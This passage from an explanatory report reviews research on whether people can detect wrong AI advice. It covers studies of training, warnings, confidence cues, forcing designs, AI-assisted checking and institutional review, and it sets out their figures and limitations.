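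Goldman ends by asking what kinds of education and go-betweens could give novices better grounds for trusting experts. This suggests a standard of fairness that is easier to meet than equal expertise, namely that everyone should have access to good evidence about whom and what to trust.

### Do experts keep more control?

Experts depend on others even within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then worked through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

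Somebody on the team had done each step, though, and the authors met to argue over the analysis. Hardwig suggests that in such cases the knowledge may belong to the group rather than to any single member. When a data scientist has agents write code that nobody reads, perhaps no one knows how the result came about. The data scientist is then trusting the agents to be reliable, just as a novice would.

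Expertise makes control easier to recover. An expert who has delegated an analysis can inspect the code when a figure looks odd, or redo a part by hand, while a novice has to find someone else to do it. This helps only if experts notice the problem, have time to act and have kept up their skills.

Professional expertise offers little protection in personal matters. An oncologist who would spot a chatbot's mistake about a drug dose is no better than anyone else at noticing that a message it drafted to their partner doesn't express what they feel.

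## Can training, design or AI checkers close the gap?

Several remedies lead people to reject more of an AI's wrong answers, but most seem to make them reject more right answers too. Researchers have also rarely tested these remedies on the people who are worst at checking. To close the gap, a remedy would have to help people reject more wrong answers while still accepting about as many right ones, and it would have to help weak checkers most.

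Rejecting correct advice matters more as AI improves. Suppose a warning raises someone's catch rate by 20 percentage points and lowers their uptake rate by 5. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the two effects cancel out (0.2 × 20 = 0.8 × 5). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the warning lowers accuracy by almost 4 points. The warning could still be worthwhile if the AI's errors are much more dangerous than missing good advice.

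### Training

The trial of AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

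| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors' reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower than those of the group given correct advice. Some of that difference comes from missing out on correct advice rather than from being misled. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much worse the bad advice was than no advice.

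The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to AI errors, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because it also enrolled only people with AI training. A proper test would train a random half of the doctors and then show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

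Research with school pupils does include an untrained group, and its results are more hopeful. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 76 middle-school pupils attended a two-hour workshop before using a chatbot for science tasks, and 40 did not. The workshop covered how language models work, why they make things up or flatter users, and a few habits such as adding context to a request. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* reports follow-up question rates of 59% with the workshop and 28% without. Trained pupils also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. That is the right skill to measure, but a single accuracy figure can't show whether they caught more errors, trusted more right answers, or both.

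A short text may help less than a workshop. In one study, students solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. Reading an explanation of how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not significantly reduce that share, but it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

Few training trials focus on people likely to find checking hard. In one that does, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues recruited Australian adults without a university education and tested an animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Their main measure was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT such questions in lower-risk and higher-risk situations. Knowing when not to ask is useful, but it is a different skill from noticing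 a wrong answer.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Telling people to be suspicious of AI advice is easy, but it can backfire. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

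A more specific reminder did better in one experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which they had to estimate the number of beans. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some people saw the plain advice, and others saw one of three altered versions:

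- The advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words that the model had been less sure of.
- The advice gave the reasoning but left out the final answer.

The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The last column gives d′, a measure of the ability to tell right advice from wrong, calculated from the two rates.

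| Version | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| No final answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

The reminder was the only version that reliably improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. But that result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and came from only two questions, and the reminder did not reliably improve the balance on the jar task. Bo and colleagues tested three versions on two tasks, so one such result could easily be chance. They also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

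The other two versions made people more cautious about all advice, although the drops in how often they followed correct advice could be due to chance. If those drops are real, highlighting helps only when at least 44% of the advice people disagree with is wrong, and leaving out the answer helps only when at least 30% of it is wrong.

A disclaimer may have no effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Warning them that the chatbot's training data were uncertain did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. The experiment measured impressions rather than checking, so the warning might still have made people check more carefully.

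Richer displays don't reliably help people check AI advice either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared simpler and richer displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the richer display, people followed more of the right advice (77.4% versus 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). They made the right decision more often overall (about 67% of the time versus 62%), simply because they followed the AI more and it was usually right.

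Links to sources look more promising than explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises work by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations can make people rely more on a chatbot, while sources can help them reject its wrong answers. Both can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

### Traffic lights for doctors

A second trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings that varied from case to case. Seventy-two doctors with AI training reviewed six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and a coloured light.

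According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. It was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT were right 90% of the time, an average confidence of 85% would give a red light.

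Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is the best evidence so far that a change in design can help trained professionals. But the published result combines sound and flawed cases, so we can't tell whether the cues also led doctors to reject some correct advice. The average gain would be about 7.5 points if the cues raised scores by 15 points on the flawed cases and had no effect on the others, but also if they raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the others. In a clinic where 10% of recommendations were wrong, the first pattern would raise scores by 1.5 points and the second would lower them by 2.5.

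The lights may also look more useful in this trial than they would be in practice. The researchers put the errors into the recommendations deliberately, so the rating models were judging mistakes that ChatGPT had not made. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which might well rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two might share some of them. A trial with ChatGPT's own errors would show how often the light turns green on a wrong diagnosis. It is also unclear whether the cues helped inexperienced doctors most, although the researchers planned to examine this.

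### Questions that challenge the user

Software can ask people to question an answer instead of rating it for them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people on five writing tasks. In each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft, and three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before deciding whether the work was ready, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions to answer.

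According to the paper's abstract, asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants with these questions accepted flawed work least often, and significantly less often than those who considered a changed step. But no kind of question significantly reduced overreliance or improved overall accuracy compared with having none. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, links the assumptions questions with lower accuracy than no questions. The paper describes its two rankings as consistent although they point in opposite directions, so one may contain a reporting error. Until someone resolves this, the experiment gives little reason to add such questions to a product.

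Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted flawed work most often.

Experts may also resent being challenged. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two prototypes that ask questions instead of simply giving answers, one about paintings and the other about privacy risks in AI products. Some experts found the questions condescending or redundant. Some novices treated the same systems as expert authorities and may have given their suggestions too much weight. The observations come from only 25 people, but they suggest that it is hard to write questions that help both groups. An expert has already considered a question such as "What does this plan assume?", and a novice may not know enough to answer it.

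von Davier and colleagues suggest adapting the questions to the user's expertise. Software would then need to know who the experts are, and people's ratings of their own skill are often unreliable. A better guide might be how many planted errors each person has caught.

### Answering first

Software can make people form their own answer before they see the AI's by hiding the AI's answer until they commit to one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two similar ones, one that made people wait for the AI's answer and one that showed it only on request. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested which ingredient to replace and what to use instead.

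| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the catch rate, but people using them still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Calculations from the table suggest that, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient on about 72% of meals with ordinary explanations and about 67% with a forcing design. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right 95% of the time.

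The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Answering first might also make people defend their first answer. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had already given an answer were reluctant to switch even when the AI was right.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that the designs would widen gaps between people, so they compared participants above and below the median on need for cognition. These are the results for meals the AI got wrong.

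| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

They conclude that people with a high need for cognition benefited most. Only the high scorers improved significantly on the complete decision, but both groups improved by similar amounts on finding the ingredient. A significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, so the evidence for a widening gap is fairly weak. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers showed no such difference. Stricter designs might therefore be more acceptable to low scorers, who need them most.

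Later evidence on this is limited. Ghosh and colleagues also measured need for cognition and found only a marginal link with accuracy across all their groups. That result doesn't show whether their questions helped high scorers more.

### Using AI to help people check

If people struggle to check long or difficult outputs, AI could do some of the checking. The study by Shi and colleagues described at the start is the largest test of this idea, with 35,613 judgements. Overall accuracy barely changed when Claude Sonnet suggested candidate answers or Gemini split the task into parts.

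On questions the models got wrong when they answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Both results can be true because people did better with help on the questions the models got right. The table converts the percentages into right answers per 100 questions.

| People's right answers | Without help | With Sonnet | Without help | With Gemini |
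|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model was right | 49.8 | 54.6 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Where the model was wrong | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Total | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

(The two "without help" columns describe the same human answers, divided according to which questions each model got right.)

With Gemini's help, people gained about 7 right answers where the model was right and lost about 5 where it was wrong. That is an improvement if the person's answer is final, but it makes people less useful for correcting the model, because the model would have given the extra right answers anyway. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either Sonnet or the people had it would score 78.0% using unaided people, but only about 72% using people Sonnet had helped.

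The details suggest how this happens. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive AI and 16% on questions about which reply a person had preferred. The order was random and the model's confidence was hidden, so something else must have made the wrong answer look better. Gemini was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of them, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

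When people judged detailed plans for a robot or other AI agent, their accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

These comparisons are between separate groups of people, so they don't prove that the help caused the differences. Only 11 people judged the unsafe plans without help, compared with 21 who had Sonnet's help and 43 who had Gemini's, so a few unusually careful people could have made the unaided group look good. The models' standalone answers also sometimes differed from the advice people saw. For example, on two sets of factual questions, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not.

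Results also varied widely by subject. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, while Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that called for a web search. An employer would therefore need to test an AI assistant on the kind of work its staff do.

A second model can replace the human checker, but it may share the first model's errors. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A person who judges first without help is therefore a more independent check than another chatbot. But it is hard to know when to believe the person. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of methods for choosing between the human and AI answers, and even the best rule in each case scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or the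 AI alone.

They suggest asking people for their own judgement first, or showing them the evidence the AI found without its verdict. The second approach did well in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, but it would suit weak checkers only if they could understand the evidence.

### Review by other people

Institutions can protect people who can't check an AI's output on their own. A junior radiologist who accepts a wrong AI reading does less harm if a senior colleague looks at the scan before treatment starts. The hospital can add this review without first making the junior an expert or changing anyone's thinking habits.

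A second reviewer helps most when they judge independently. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 40% of an AI's errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved the work, and so catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the total falls to 52%. Reviewers can also reject correct answers. If each independently rejects 5% of correct answers and either can block an answer, together they will block nearly 10% of correct answers.

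Gaube and colleagues divide this kind of oversight into three layers and give the example of an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans:

- A radiologist corrects the AI's reading of a particular patient's scan.
- Developers or safety officers look for patterns across many scans and have the system retrained or redesigned.
- A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by requiring retraining after patients report problems.

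The second layer can reveal patterns of error that no individual would notice. If an AI misses one rare type of bleed, each of 30 radiologists might see a single case a year and consider it bad luck. A hospital that logged every correction would see 30 similar failures and could warn everyone.

Institutions can also build tests so that people don't have to judge each output. A software company can write automatic checks for its most serious failures, and mathematicians can have a computer verify a proof. Employers can plant errors and tell staff which ones they missed, which would give them feedback. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, feedback and payment together doubled the share of wrong answers people rejected, without making them reject more right ones.

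None of this works if the reviewers have no time, no authority or no more knowledge than the people they supervise. A manager who approves 200 AI-written reports an hour can barely check them. Review also depends on a supply of experts, which could shrink if junior staff learn less because AI does their work.

Access to support is the larger problem for equality. A novice in a good hospital or law firm has colleagues, paid databases and a complaints procedure. Someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms or uses one to write their own court claim usually has none of these, and may be using AI because they can't afford professional help. The European rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, so they do little for most private conversations with a general chatbot.

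Some checks are already free or cheap, such as searching for a cited court case or phoning a nurse. They help only people who know that an answer needs checking, and they expose only some kinds of error. Legal aid centres, public health lines and business advisers could offer short reviews of AI-written work, and researchers could test this service by offering it to a random half of applicants. The researchers could plant the same errors in both groups' AI advice to see whether the service gave the most help to people with the least education and money. They would correct the errors before anyone acted on them.
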